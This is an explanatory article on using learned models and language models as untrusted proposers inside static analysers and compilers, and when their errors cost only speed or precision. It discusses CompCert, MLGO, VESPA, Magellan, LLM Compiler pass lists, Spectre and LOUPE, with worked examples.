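# Learned models as heuristics in program analysis, and when their errors are harmless

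## Sound analysis, heuristics and the case for an untrusted proposer

Static analysis examines a program's text, without running it, to establish what the program can do when it runs. Compilers use it to decide which optimisations are safe, and bug-finding tools use it to warn of crashes and security holes. Sound analysis, the strictest kind, aims to prove that a whole class of errors cannot occur. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, the report of an October 2025 seminar by Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, describes sound analysis as indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems. It reports that elsewhere many companies rely on shallow syntax checks that leave serious flaws in place.

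Analysers and compilers increasingly use learned models to predict things that are hard to compute. These predictions will sometimes be wrong, and how much an error matters depends on how the rest of the tool uses the prediction, as a small program can illustrate.

### One program, tracked as ranges

```
1  x = read()             # a whole number from 0 to 5
2  y = 10 - 2*x
3  z = x + y
4  table[z] = 1           # the table has 12 cells, 0 to 11
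5  i = 0
6  while i < 100:
7      i = i + 1
8  w = 1000 / (200 - i)
```

The interval domain, the simplest useful analysis of numbers, keeps one range per variable, from the lowest value it might hold to the highest. Line 1 gives x the range [0, 5]. On line 2, 2x lies in [0, 10], so y lies in [0, 10] too. On line 3, the analyser adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together, which gives z the range [0, 15]. The table stops at cell 11, so the analyser warns that line 4 may write outside it.

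In fact line 4 never does, because z always equals 10 − x, which lies between 5 and 10. The interval domain does not record that y falls as x rises, so it also allows the impossible pair x = 5, y = 10. The range [0, 15] is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every value z can take and some that it cannot. The warning is a false alarm because the error it reports cannot occur. An analysis that tracked the relation 2x + y = 10 would need more computation, but it would give z the range [5, 10] and raise no warning. It would have higher precision, meaning that it includes fewer impossible behaviours and so raises fewer false alarms.

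If the table is shrunk to ten cells, 0 to 9, the program fails only when x is 0. The interval analysis still warns, this time correctly. A different tool that estimated the range of z from test runs with x from 1 to 5 would get [5, 9] and report nothing. That is a missed bug, a real error that an analysis fails to report. An analysis is sound if it accounts for every possible execution, so that people can rely on its "no error" verdict under stated assumptions. One assumption here is that `read()` never returns −2, which would make z equal 12.

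At the top of the loop, the range of i starts as [0, 0], then grows to [0, 1] after one pass and [0, 2] after two. Continuing like this would take a hundred rounds here, and might never finish on a loop with no known limit. Analysers therefore use a shortcut called widening, which sets a bound to infinity when it keeps growing. The range of i becomes "0 or more" at the top of the loop and "100 or more" after it. The second range includes 200, so the analyser warns of division by zero on line 8, although i is always exactly 100 there. Many analysers then run a tightening pass, which would recover the 100 in this program but fails on more complex loops.

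This happens in practice. Ferrara and colleagues describe a warning about an overflow in a sum a + b. The ranges are too wide partly because of a function's parameters and partly because of widening earlier in the analysis. The user can state what values the parameters may take, but the seminar's participants could suggest little for the widening beyond an annotation along the lines of "tool, try harder here".

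### Why analysers are full of guesses

Better engineering can reduce false alarms and missed bugs, but it cannot eliminate both. If we start with any program P that never touches the table and add a write to cell 99 at the end, the new program writes out of range exactly when P halts. An analyser that always correctly reported whether a program writes out of range could therefore be used to decide, for every program, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, and Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

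A sound analyser gets round this by tolerating false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that flags every line of every program is sound. It is harder to be precise without taking too much time or memory, and theory gives much less guidance on how to do that. Tool builders therefore use rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which relations between variables to track, where to widen and how far, and which function calls to analyse separately. Compiler writers do the same when they decide which variables to keep in fast storage. A model trained on a lot of code may pick up regularities that no hand-written rule captures, so these decisions are an obvious place to use one.

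Widening also shows how an analyser can use a guess without trusting it. Suppose a programmer, a model or a random number generator suggests a range for i at the top of the loop. The analyser can test the suggestion by checking that the range contains the starting value 0 and that, if i is in the range before a pass through the loop, it is still in the range afterwards.

| Suggested range for i | Result of one pass | Consequence |
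|---|---|---|
| [0, 50] | [1, 51], which leaves the range | The analyser rejects it and uses "0 or more"; the false alarm on line 8 stays |
| [0, 500] | [1, 100], which stays inside | The analyser accepts it, but the range is loose and the false alarm stays |
| [0, 100] | [1, 100], which stays inside | The analyser accepts it; i is exactly 100 on line 8 and the false alarm goes |

No suggestion, however bad, can hide a real error. Ferrara and colleagues propose this treatment for facts that developers supply while writing code. The analyser should not assume these facts are true, but it can soundly use them as stopping points for widening. They sketch a similar approach for large language models in floating-point analysis, where a model would offer hints to narrow a computationally intensive search and traditional tools would validate the result.

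### The argument and its premises

The loop test is one instance of a general argument. Call the untrusted component that suggests an answer the proposer, whether a machine learned it or a person wrote it. The checker is the deterministic component that accepts or rejects the suggestion. The fallback is what the system does when it has no acceptable proposal, as when the analyser above returned to "0 or more". Write R(x, y) for "y is a correct answer to problem x", and f(x) for the fallback's answer. The system outputs the proposal y if the checker accepts it, and f(x) otherwise. Then:

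1. Whenever the checker accepts y for x, R(x, y) holds.
2. R(x, f(x)) holds for every x.
3. Therefore the system's output is correct for every x, whatever the proposer does.

The proof has one case for acceptance and one for rejection, and neither uses any fact about the proposer. A checker that satisfies statement 1 is sound. The conclusion does not require completeness, the converse property that the checker accepts every correct proposal. A checker that rejected everything would still be sound, but the system would always run its fallback and the proposer would be useless.

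Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, especially when the proposer also supplies evidence, called a certificate. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, illustrate this with the problem of colouring the points of a network in two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. A plain program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program that answers yes also returns a colouring, which the checker verifies by looking at each link once. If it answers no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. The user can check this without knowing that every uncolourable network contains such a loop. The checker rejects any answer with a faulty certificate, so it may reject a correct answer but will not accept a wrong one.

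Other designs restrict the proposer to options that are all correct, so they don't check its individual answers. For example, an analyser can let a model choose between the interval domain and a slower relational analysis, provided that both are sound. The designer has to establish only once that every option is sound, and after that a bad choice only makes the analysis slower or less precise.

Mehlhorn's slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, give an example from Gerhard Goos in which one task calls for both guaranteeing a property in advance and checking one afterwards. A sorting routine must keep the same items and put them in order. Checking afterwards that the items are the same is provably as hard as sorting, but if the routine can move items only by swapping two of them, none can be lost or invented. Order is hard to guarantee in advance for an arbitrary routine but easy to check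 with a single scan of the output. A learned model could choose the swaps, and the worst it could produce would be a list that fails the scan.

Applying the argument to a real tool takes more than the two premises suggest. All of the following have to hold:

1. The checker is sound as running code, and not only as an algorithm on paper. Where the design restricts the proposer, every option on the menu really is correct.
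2. The property R covers what people care about. The argument protects nothing outside it.
3. The checker's account of the programming language matches what the machine will do.
4. The fallback exists and is correct. A tool without one can stop with an error, which avoids a wrong answer by giving none.
5. The proposer influences the result only through its proposal. It cannot overwrite the checker's memory, stall the tool indefinitely or substitute another answer after acceptance.

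The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold: the checker, the specification of R, the semantics of the language and any remaining assumptions. The design removes only the proposer from the trusted base. This is worthwhile when the remaining parts are small and stable, but not when the checker is as intricate as what it checks.

### Where the design comes from

These ideas predate machine learning in program analysis. In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues built LCF, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people construct formal proofs and guards against invalid ones. *Edinburgh LCF*, a 1979 book by Michael Gordon, Milner and Christopher Wadsworth, describes the system. Only a small core of LCF could create objects of the type "theorem", and it could do so only by applying the logic's rules of inference. Users could write any proof-search program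 on top of that core. A bad program would fail to find a proof, but it could not produce a false theorem.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies this kind of checking to software from untrusted producers. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys it. The recipient computes the statement to be proved from the code, then checks that the enclosed proof proves it. Tampering with the package usually causes a rejection, and if an altered package still passes, the altered code is also safe. According to Necula, the recipient has to trust only the implementation of a simple validation algorithm and the soundness of the policy.

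His worked example also shows how narrow a guarantee can be. It is a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires the routine to respect the memory layout of the surrounding system and return an integer, but the integer need not be the correct sum, so a routine that returned zero for every list would pass.

Translation validation brought the idea to compilers. Proving a compiler correct once and for all is laborious, and every revision means redoing the proof, which discourages improvements. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each output of the compiler against its input instead. They divided the validator in the same way, into an elaborate analyser that searches for a proof that the two programs correspond and a checker that decides whether to accept the proof. The checker is simple enough to verify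 almost by inspection. Their compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for reactive systems, into C. In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000), Necula applied the method to the widely used GNU C compiler, comparing the program before and after each pass without help from the optimiser.

The closest precedent for today's learned components is probably the register allocator in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that, for programs free of undefined behaviour, the code it generates behaves as the source does. A register allocator decides which of a function's variables go into the processor's few registers and which into slower memory. CompCert once had a proved allocator, but it handled variables that did not fit in registers crudely, storing them after every definition and reloading them before every use. This was tolerable on processors with many registers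 but inadequate on the x86, which has few. In *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, Rideau and Leroy (2010) judged that more sophisticated strategies would be daunting to prove correct, so they left the allocator unproved and wrote a validator to check its results.

The validator matches the instructions before and after allocation, then works backwards through the code, collecting equations of the form "variable x has the same value as register r at this point". If the allocator has wrongly put two variables with different values into one register while the program still needs both, an assignment to one makes the equation for the other impossible to guarantee, and the validator rejects the result. Rideau and Leroy proved the validator sound in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. Proving the validator instead of the allocator left them less code to verify and let them try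 new allocators without redoing any proofs. But they accepted weaker completeness, so the compiler may refuse a program it ought to handle. CompCert's current source documentation, *Module Allocation*, shows that the compiler then reports an invalid register allocation and stops, with no second allocator to try.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what must still be correct for CompCert's guarantees to hold. This includes the core of Coq that checks proofs, the software that turns Coq definitions into a running program, and CompCert's formal description of C. That description once departed from the C standard on a scoping rule, so a small test program reserved three bytes where the standard requires four. No validator could have caught the mistake, because the validator relied on the same description.

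They also uncovered an easily overlooked assumption that the allocator always returns the same output for the same input. Coq treats the allocator as a mathematical function, so its proofs may rely on this. Monniaux and Boulmé give a toy program in which the external function returns a counter that goes up at each call. Coq proves that two successive calls return equal values, but the values compare as unequal in the compiled program. The real allocator also keeps a few variables between calls. Monniaux and Boulmé thought it unlikely that CompCert would ever call it twice on the same input and go wrong because the outputs differed, but not obvious that this could never happen. CompCert-KVX, an offshoot of CompCert, uses a formal model for some of its untrusted components that allows different outputs for the same input. Language models' output is often partly random, so using one as the proposer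 would routinely violate the assumption.

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, used language-model agents as the proposer. Their framework, EquiVM, deals with contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain whose code nobody can change after deployment. An agent writes a proof that the deployed code behaves as a readable specification describes, and the proof assistant Lean checks it. Agents completed such proofs for 35 production contracts. The proofs for the nine contracts recorded in detail took between six and 35 hours each. The trusted base excludes both the agents and the compiler that produced the code. It includes the formal model of the Ethereum machine, Lean's core and three logical axioms, Lean's compiler (because some computations are too demanding for the core), and the definition of what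 it means for code to match a specification. That definition ignores execution fees and event logs, so a proof would not reveal a discrepancy in either.

Four questions bring out how far the argument carries for any such component. CompCert's allocator gives comparatively clean answers.

1. What does the proposer propose? An assignment of variables to registers and memory slots, with the rewritten code that goes with it.
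2. What accepts the proposal? A validator with a machine-checked proof of soundness.
3. What happens on rejection? Compilation stops with an error.
4. What harm can a wrong guess still do? It can make the compiled program slow or leave the user with no compiled program. Wrong code can result only if something in the trusted base is also at fault.

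## Predictions inside compilers and processors that can cost only speed

Many of a compiler's decisions, unlike CompCert's register assignments, need no validator because either choice produces a correct program. If a model makes only such decisions, its mistakes should only reduce speed or increase space use.

Inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body, is the best-studied of these decisions. It removes the overhead of the call and often lets the compiler simplify the copy, for instance by deleting a test whose outcome the caller's arguments determine. But copies can make the program larger, and a larger program may run slower because less of it fits in the instruction cache, a small, fast memory for code. Choosing the best set of calls to inline is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every program, and compilers rely on heuristics.

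In LLVM, the open-source framework behind the C and C++ compiler clang, the register allocator places variables in registers one at a time. When a variable needs a register and none is free, the allocator may evict another variable, which is then kept in slower memory for part of the time. Evicting the wrong one adds instructions to store and reload values, but the program still computes the same result.

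Compilers also choose the order of a function's code in memory. They divide the function into basic blocks, runs of instructions that execute from first to last without a jump in between. Processors fetch neighbouring instructions quickly, so blocks that usually run one after the other should sit next to each other. *VESPA* (Moreira, Ottoni and Pereira, 2021) gives an example with a simple model that assigns a penalty to each move from one block to another. The penalty is zero if the second block directly follows the first in memory, and otherwise equals the number of times the program makes that move.

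Their example is a loop that runs about 100 times. Block C tests a value, then continues to D 98 times and to E twice. Both lead to F, which returns to block B at the top of the loop. In alphabetical order, D has to jump over E to reach F, and the program makes 201 jumps: 1 to leave the loop, 2 from C to E, 98 from D to F and 100 from F back to B. If E moves to the end, D runs straight into F, which removes 98 jumps. E now has to jump back to F, which adds 2, so the total falls to 105. The compiler adds or removes jumps to match the order it picks, so both versions compute the same results.

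### Guessing which way branches go

A good layout depends on knowing how often the program takes each path. Developers usually measure this by running the program and recording a profile, a count of how often each branch went each way. BOLT, a tool that rearranges the machine code of a finished program, normally uses such a profile. Collecting one can be inconvenient, and may be impractical for some software, such as apps on users' phones.

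VESPA predicts the profile instead. For each two-way branch, it extracts features from the machine code, such as the type of comparison and whether the branch jumps backwards, as loops do. A neural network turns these features into a probability that the program will take the branch. An older algorithm by Wu and Larus converts the probabilities into estimated counts, which BOLT uses in place of measured ones. Moreira and colleagues trained the network on 513,316 branches with recorded behaviour, then tested it on four large programs: the compilers clang and GCC, and the database systems MySQL and PostgreSQL. They compared the results with what clang produces at -O3, its highest setting for speed.

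| What BOLT worked from | Result compared with clang -O3 |
|---|---|
| A real profile | 34.46% faster on average |
| A real profile without indirect jumps (those whose destination the program computes as it runs) | 19.13% faster on average |
| VESPA's predictions | 5.47% faster on average |
| No profile | About 2% faster on most of the programs |
| A rule that every branch always goes the same way | Worse code for all four programs |

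VESPA recovered only a modest part of what real measurements offer. Moreira and colleagues think the 19.13% figure is the fairer comparison, since their model made no predictions for indirect jumps. The fixed rule is more relevant than VESPA to the argument about harmless errors, because it is wrong about a great many branches and those errors only made the program slower. This assumes that BOLT has correctly reconstructed the program's control flow from its machine code, which is itself a hard problem.

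### Neural networks inside LLVM

VESPA was a research prototype. The same year, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, described a way to put learned models into LLVM itself, aimed at production use. They started with inlining to reduce code size. To keep the output correct, they "replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". The model decides whether to inline a call, and LLVM's existing code carries out the inlining.

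LLVM handles correctness before it consults the model. For example, according to *Machine Learning*, LLVM's documentation of the framework, the model is not consulted about a function that the programmer has marked "no inline" or a variable that the allocator must not evict. LLVM uses the model only to judge benefit, such as whether to accept a larger function now because later simplifications may shrink it.

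The network takes 11 numbers as input, including the sizes of the two functions, how many callers each has and how many of the call's arguments are constants. Nobody knows the best decision for a given call, so Trofin and colleagues could not train on correct answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a score. The ideal score for one act of inlining would be

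score = caller's size before − caller's size after + callee's size, if the compiler can now delete the callee.

Suppose inlining a 40-byte function makes its caller 30 bytes larger. If that was the only call to the function, the compiler deletes the original and the program shrinks by 10 bytes. If other calls remain, the program grows by 30. In practice the compiler does not know these sizes when it inlines, because it generates machine code later. Trofin and colleagues therefore scored whole runs. They first trained the network to imitate LLVM's hand-written heuristic, then compiled many files with it and adjusted its parameters θ after each round. In simplified form, the adjustment is

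θ ← θ + α (R − B) Σ ∇ log π(a | s).

R is the total size saved in a run, B is a baseline such as the saving from the old heuristic, α sets the step size, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to decision a in situation s. The adjustment makes all of a run's decisions more likely if the run saves more than the baseline, and less likely if it saves less.

On the search application used for training, this method made the code 4.95% smaller than LLVM's -Oz, its setting for smallest code. A deeper network trained by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters, reached 5.94% but needed far more computation. On other software, the savings were as high as 7%. The savings shrank somewhat over four months as the programs and compiler changed, but remained worthwhile. The network added about 1% to total compile time.

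Training stops before the compiler ships, so the network's parameters are fixed and the same input gives the same output. Monniaux and Boulmé showed how CompCert's proofs can depend on that property. Companies that compile large programs also want it because it lets them reuse the results of earlier compilations.

The network decides whether to inline a call only when either choice is legal, so its decisions need no correctness check. LLVM's one limit is a cap on how much a unit of code may grow, because a bad policy could inline so much that the code, though correct, became very slow for later stages to process. If the policy still causes trouble in a particular file, engineers can switch that file back to an earlier policy or to the hand-written heuristic.

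Google has used these models in production. Qian and Trofin (2022), in a blog post also called *MLGO*, reported a 6.3% size reduction for C++ code in Fuchsia, a Google operating system. For register allocation, a model that chooses which variable to evict let large data-centre applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, reported size savings of up to 20% across Google's projects, but the typical saving could be much smaller. Google made all these measurements on its own software. LLVM's documentation lists learned replacements for only two of the compiler's many heuristics, inlining for size and eviction.

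### Heuristics written by a language model

A neural network is hard to maintain inside a compiler, and nobody can read it to find out why it made a decision. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to write the heuristic as ordinary C++ code. The model proposes a function, and the system rebuilds LLVM with it, compiles a large real program and measures the result. That score guides the next round of proposals. A separate tuner can adjust the numerical thresholds, which takes less compute than having the language model rewrite the code.

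For inlining, the search began with a rule that never inlines anything, which is a correct but poor policy. After a day and a half, it had found a heuristic that made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's hand-written heuristic did. The new heuristic has 143 lines and LLVM's has 2,115, although LLVM's also has to serve goals other than size. Much of the new heuristic's advantage comes from inlining functions that have a single caller, which removes both the call and the separate copy of the function. Across more than ten production programs, it reduced size by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network Google was already using. Because that difference is so small, readability is a stronger reason to prefer the written heuristic than its results are.

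Improving speed was much harder. Starting from the same rule, a search with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at 2.4% slower than LLVM's heuristic. Gemini 3 Pro took about a week to match the heuristic, and beat it by 0.61% when Chen and colleagues started the search from the older model's best attempt. In register allocation, the search ended with a rule that gives every variable the same priority, which came within 0.15% of LLVM's elaborate rules.

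Chen and colleagues write that the compiler's output is always correct for any policy that integrates successfully, because LLVM checks whether inlining is legal before it runs the heuristic. This claim assumes more about generated code than about a neural network, which can only return a number. In the version that gave the best results, the generated C++ function receives the call itself in a form it could modify, and it has access to LLVM's programming interfaces, some of which alter the program under compilation. C++ does not restrict such a function to reading the program. The guarantee therefore also requires that the function do nothing except return its decision, which is the last of the five conditions in the previous section. A reviewer can check 143 lines for this, but the check must be repeated whenever the search produces a new version.

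The legality checks matter just as much. They rely on facts about the program from conventional analysis, and if a model supplied those facts instead, its errors could make the program incorrect. *DFA-Net* (Brauckmann, da Silva et al., 2025) trained a network to predict such facts, including which instructions depend on the results of others. On complex programs, the network scored perfectly on two of the four analyses tested, but its F1 score for data dependencies was 0.761. F1 combines the share of predicted facts that are true with the share of true facts that are predicted, and a perfect score is 1. A compiler that relied on these predictions could swap two instructions that must stay in order, which would make the program compute the wrong answer.

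### A guarded call

A compiler can still make use of an uncertain fact if the program tests it while running. Take an indirect call, in which the program computes which function to call. A drawing program might call whichever function draws the current shape. Such calls are slow, partly because the compiler cannot inline a function it cannot identify. If a model predicts that the shape will usually be a circle, the compiler can write:

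```
if target == draw_circle:     # the guard: 1 cycle
    draw_circle(shape)        # predicted direct call: 2 cycles
else:
    target(shape)             # ordinary indirect call: 10 cycles
```

The model predicts which function an indirect call will reach. Each time the call runs, a guard checks the prediction, and if it is wrong, the program makes the original indirect call. The program therefore reaches the function it would have called anyway, whatever the model predicts. The cycle counts here are illustrative, and a cycle is one tick of the processor's clock.

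A correct guess costs 1 + 2 = 3 cycles and a wrong one 1 + 10 = 11. If the guess is right a fraction p of the time, the expected cost is

3p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 8p.

| Hit rate p | Expected cost in cycles | Compared with 10 for the plain indirect call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10% slower |
| 0.125 | 10 | the same |
| 0.5 | 7 | 30% faster |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 62% faster |
| 1 | 3 | 70% faster |

The guess saves time on average if it is right more than one time in eight, which is an easy target for a model. A wrong guess adds only one cycle, because the compiler inserted a single guard. If the code tried twenty wrong guesses in a row, the call would take 30 cycles and still be correct. Guaranteeing that errors affect only speed does not limit the slowdown, so the designer has to set that limit separately, as LLVM does with its cap on code growth.

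### When a legal choice exposes a compiler bug

All of this assumes that every option open to the model is correct. Compilers have bugs, and some appear only after an unusual sequence of decisions. People have found many of the bugs in the standard sequences through years of use and testing, but a learned policy may choose a sequence that few programs have been compiled with.

The best evidence comes from models that choose the order of optimisation passes. A pass is one step of the compiler's work, such as inlining or removing unused code. Each pass should preserve the program's meaning, so in theory any order of passes should too. *CompilerGym* (Cummins, Wasti and colleagues, 2021) introduced an environment in which models could learn to choose among 124 LLVM passes. The environment replays earlier results to check that they are reproducible, and this exposed a faulty pass that gave inconsistent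 output because it sorted blocks of code by their memory address. Cummins and colleagues removed the pass from the environment.

Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) faced the risk on a larger scale in *Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, where they trained language models to write a list of passes for each program. They excluded passes that by design do not preserve a program's meaning, but still warned that running the others in untested orders could expose subtle errors. To catch these errors, they built PassListEval, which applies a proposed list to 164 small C++ programs, each with its own tests, and rejects the list if the compiler or any test fails.

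They first used the tool on their training data. A random search had tried thousands of lists per program and kept the one that gave the smallest result. Of the 1,704,443 distinct lists kept, 167,971 (9.85%) caused an error during compilation or when a test program ran. That total includes both compiler crashes, which produce no program, and wrong code, which is much worse. It measures errors in lists from the random search, not from the trained model. The search may also have inflated the figure, because it selected for small programs and a bug that deletes necessary code makes a program smaller.

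When the trained model proposed its own lists, the system tested them with PassListEval and fell back on -Oz if they failed. This design has a proposer, a checker and a fallback, but the checker is not sound, because a list can pass on 164 small programs and still break another. Cummins and colleagues recognised this and also compared the compiled benchmark programs' outputs with those from a conservative setting. The larger of the two models reduced program size by an average of 4.88% relative to -Oz, or 5.26% if the system also compiled each program with -Oz and kept the smaller version.

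A single legal inlining decision can also lead to wrong code. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, found a small program that LLVM compiled incorrectly at -O3. LLVM inlined one function into another, and the next pass then made an invalid simplification that led to a wrong memory address. The program returned 143 instead of 0. A testing tool produced the program, and no learned policy was involved.

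Models that decide on inlining within LLVM's usual sequence of passes probably carry less of this risk than models that reorder the passes freely. Trofin and colleagues also put the compiler through its normal release process with the trained model inside, so testers may find the bugs that this policy exposes. A compiler whose passes have been proved correct, such as CompCert, offers much stronger protection, because the proof also covers paths that testers did not try.

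### When slowness is the failure

In some software, a late answer is a wrong answer. Suppose a machine's controller has to make 1,000 indirect calls within 10,500 cycles. Ordinary calls always take 10,000 cycles in total, so the controller meets its deadline. Guarded calls with a hit rate of 0.9 reduce the average to 3,800 cycles, but in the worst case, when every guess misses, they take 11,000 and the controller finishes too late.

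Engineers of such systems have to plan for the worst case, so a higher average speed may not help them. A single guard adds at most one cycle per call, so its effect is easy to bound. The effect of a learned inlining policy or code layout is harder to bound in advance, because it depends on how the whole program fits into the cache. If timing matters, the design should guarantee it along with correct output.

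### Wrong guesses that leave traces

Processors also make predictions. A processor may need many cycles to determine which way a branch goes, so it predicts the direction and continues along that path, which is known as speculative execution. Once the direction is known, the processor keeps the work if the prediction was right and discards it otherwise. Moreira and colleagues point out that they make their own predictions before the program runs, while the processor's predictor learns during the run from tables of what recent branches did.

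Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, steals secrets using the work a processor discards after a wrong branch prediction. For decades before that, computer designers had treated a wrong guess as only lost time. Branch prediction had seemed an ideal case of a harmless proposer, because the branch's actual outcome checks every guess, and after a wrong one the processor can return to the branch and take the other path.

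In one version, the attacker targets code that checks whether a position lies inside a table before reading from it. The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, and then supplies one outside the table, where a secret is stored. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret and uses it to calculate the address of a second read. The check then fails and the processor discards both values. But the second read has already loaded a piece of memory into the cache, and the secret determines which piece. The attacker times further reads to find which piece loads fastest, and infers the secret from that.

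The processor undid everything that its definition of a correct result required. That definition covered the contents of registers and memory, but not the state of the cache or the time that later reads would take. In the previous section's terms, the checker was sound for a property that did not include secrecy. A low average error rate gave no protection, because the attacker chose which errors the predictor would make.

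The guarded call has the same weakness. Its guard is a branch, so the processor may predict that the shape is a circle and start running `draw_circle` on a shape that isn't one. The processor discards the results, but running the code may leave traces in the cache.

Defences restrict speculation. Software can insert a barrier that makes the processor wait for a check before a sensitive read, or force the position into the table's range so that even a speculative read stays inside. It can also stop indirect calls from using the predictor, and newer processors keep one program's branch history from influencing another's predictions. A few well-placed barriers may not slow a program noticeably, but a barrier after every branch loses much of the speed gained from prediction.

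Protection can make indirect calls several times slower, which increases the benefit of a guarded call. Suppose it lengthens an ordinary indirect call from 10 cycles to 30. The expected time with a guard is then 31 − 28p cycles, or 5.8 cycles at a hit rate of p = 0.9. The guard saves time on average if the prediction is right more than one time in 28, so even a poor prediction is useful, provided that the guard itself is safe to speculate past.

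## Learned settings inside a static analyser, safe and unsafe

A learned model can choose a static analyser's settings, just as it can choose a compiler's optimisations. A wrong value for some settings only makes the analysis slower or adds false alarms. Other settings determine whether the analyser considers part of the program's behaviour at all, and a wrong value there can hide a bug. The model's output can have the same form for both kinds of setting, such as a yes or no for each loop.

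### One loop, three treatments

```
1  p = 0
2  i = 0
3  while i < 4:
4      table[p] = 1
5      p = p + 2
6      i = i + 1
```

This loop writes to cells 0, 2, 4 and 6. All four writes are safe if the table has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, but the fourth overflows if it has only six.

An analyser can unroll the loop, analysing each pass separately with its own ranges. It can also summarise all the passes with one range per variable. Widening then replaces p's growing upper bound with infinity, so its range becomes "0 or more". A tightening step does not help, because the loop's test limits i, not p. Finally, the analyser can replace `while` with `if`, ignoring every pass after the first.

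| Treatment | Values of p considered on line 4 | Eight cells (safe) | Six cells (overflow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled exactly | 0, 2, 4, 6 | No warning | Correct warning |
| Summarised by widening | 0 or more | False alarm | Correct warning |
| Treated as running once | 0 | No warning | Missed bug |

The third treatment also leaves p at 2 after the loop, although its real value is 8, so the analyser can miss errors later in the program.

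A setting in a static analyser is a precision setting if the analyser covers everything a program can do, for every program and every value of the setting. It is a soundness setting if some values make the analyser miss real behaviour. Choosing between unrolling and widening a loop is a precision setting, so a model can make the choice without a checker. If the model can also choose to analyse the loop as if it ran only once, the choice becomes a soundness setting.

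### Learning which loops to unroll

Unrolling every loop would be too slow, partly because nested loops multiply the work. Frama-C is an open-source analyser for C, and its Eva component computes ranges like those above. Eva has a built-in rule that unrolls every loop it can prove to have fewer than a set number of passes. This rule wastes time on short loops where unrolling has no benefit, and skips long loops where it would help. Users can override the rule for individual loops, but doing so well requires detailed knowledge of the program and the analyser.

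Mattar, Perrelle and colleagues, in *LOUPE* (2025), trained a model to make these decisions. They extracted loops from a collection of more than a million C files, along with the code each loop depends on, and ran Eva twice on each piece, once with unrolling and once without. They labelled a loop "unroll" if unrolling reduced the number of warnings, which happened for only about one loop in twelve. Nobody had to inspect the warnings, because Eva is sound with or without unrolling, so any warning that disappears with the more precise analysis must have been false.

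The model is a graph neural network. It represents a piece of code as a graph whose points are program elements and whose links record syntax, control flow and dependence. Each point v starts with a list of numbers x_v describing it, and the network repeatedly updates these numbers from those of neighbouring points u:

x_v ← U((1 + ε) x_v + Σ max(0, x_u + e_uv)).

Here e_uv describes the link between u and v, and training determines the number ε and the function U. After several rounds, the network combines all the points into one estimate of whether unrolling would remove warnings.

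The model is not very accurate. On code held out from training, it found 82% of the loops that benefited from unrolling, but only 27% of the loops it picked did benefit. Mattar and colleagues favoured finding the useful loops over avoiding useless ones. So many wrong picks would be alarming in most roles, but here each one only wastes time.

They then ran Eva on a set of real open-source C projects.

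| How Eva treated loops | Warnings | Analysis time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No unrolling | 3,809 | 3,230 |
| Every loop unrolled | 3,459 | 28,319 |
| Built-in rule, limit 100 | 2,919 | 8,681 |
| LOUPE's choices | 2,442 | 3,767 |

If a run exceeded 45 minutes, Mattar and colleagues counted the full 45 minutes and the warnings from the run without unrolling, which is why unrolling everything looks worse than unrolling selectively. They report 1.5 times fewer false alarms than the built-in rule and 56% better performance. The 1.5 is the ratio of warnings removed, 1,367 with LOUPE against 890 with the built-in rule, but the number of warnings left for a user to read fell by only 16%. The 56% covers the analysis alone. Including the time to extract the loops and build the graphs, LOUPE took 6,376 seconds, still 27% less than the built-in rule.

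On the cryptographic library TweetNaCl, LOUPE left 56 warnings where the built-in rule left four, because its model missed loops that needed unrolling. On the small library kgflags, LOUPE's choices raised the analysis time from 5 seconds to 102 without removing any warnings. A bad enough choice could push an analysis past its time limit and leave the user without a result. But none of these wrong guesses could make Eva declare an unsafe program safe. Frama-C's engineers had marked 63 loops in these projects by hand, and the model's choices matched theirs on 51.

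Mattar and colleagues also tried the model on MOPSA, a different analyser, without retraining it. The number of warnings fell from 9,220 to 8,809. A model retrained on labels from MOPSA reduced it to 8,636, close to the 8,485 that remained when MOPSA unrolled every loop. Analysis with the retrained model's choices took 1,195 seconds, compared with 7,951 for unrolling every loop and 74 for unrolling none. Moving the model to MOPSA requires no new safety argument, because MOPSA is also sound whichever loops it unrolls.

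Language models can also choose precision settings. Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025), in *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*, argue that such models must stay outside the trusted base but can still be useful there. Their prototype analyses programs that pass functions as values. Suppose a program calls a function once with 1 and once with 2. If the analyser stores both arguments under the same label, it merges them and has to allow for the first call receiving 2. The language model picks the labels while the analysis runs, and an existing theorem guarantees that the analysis is sound for any labels drawn from a finite set.

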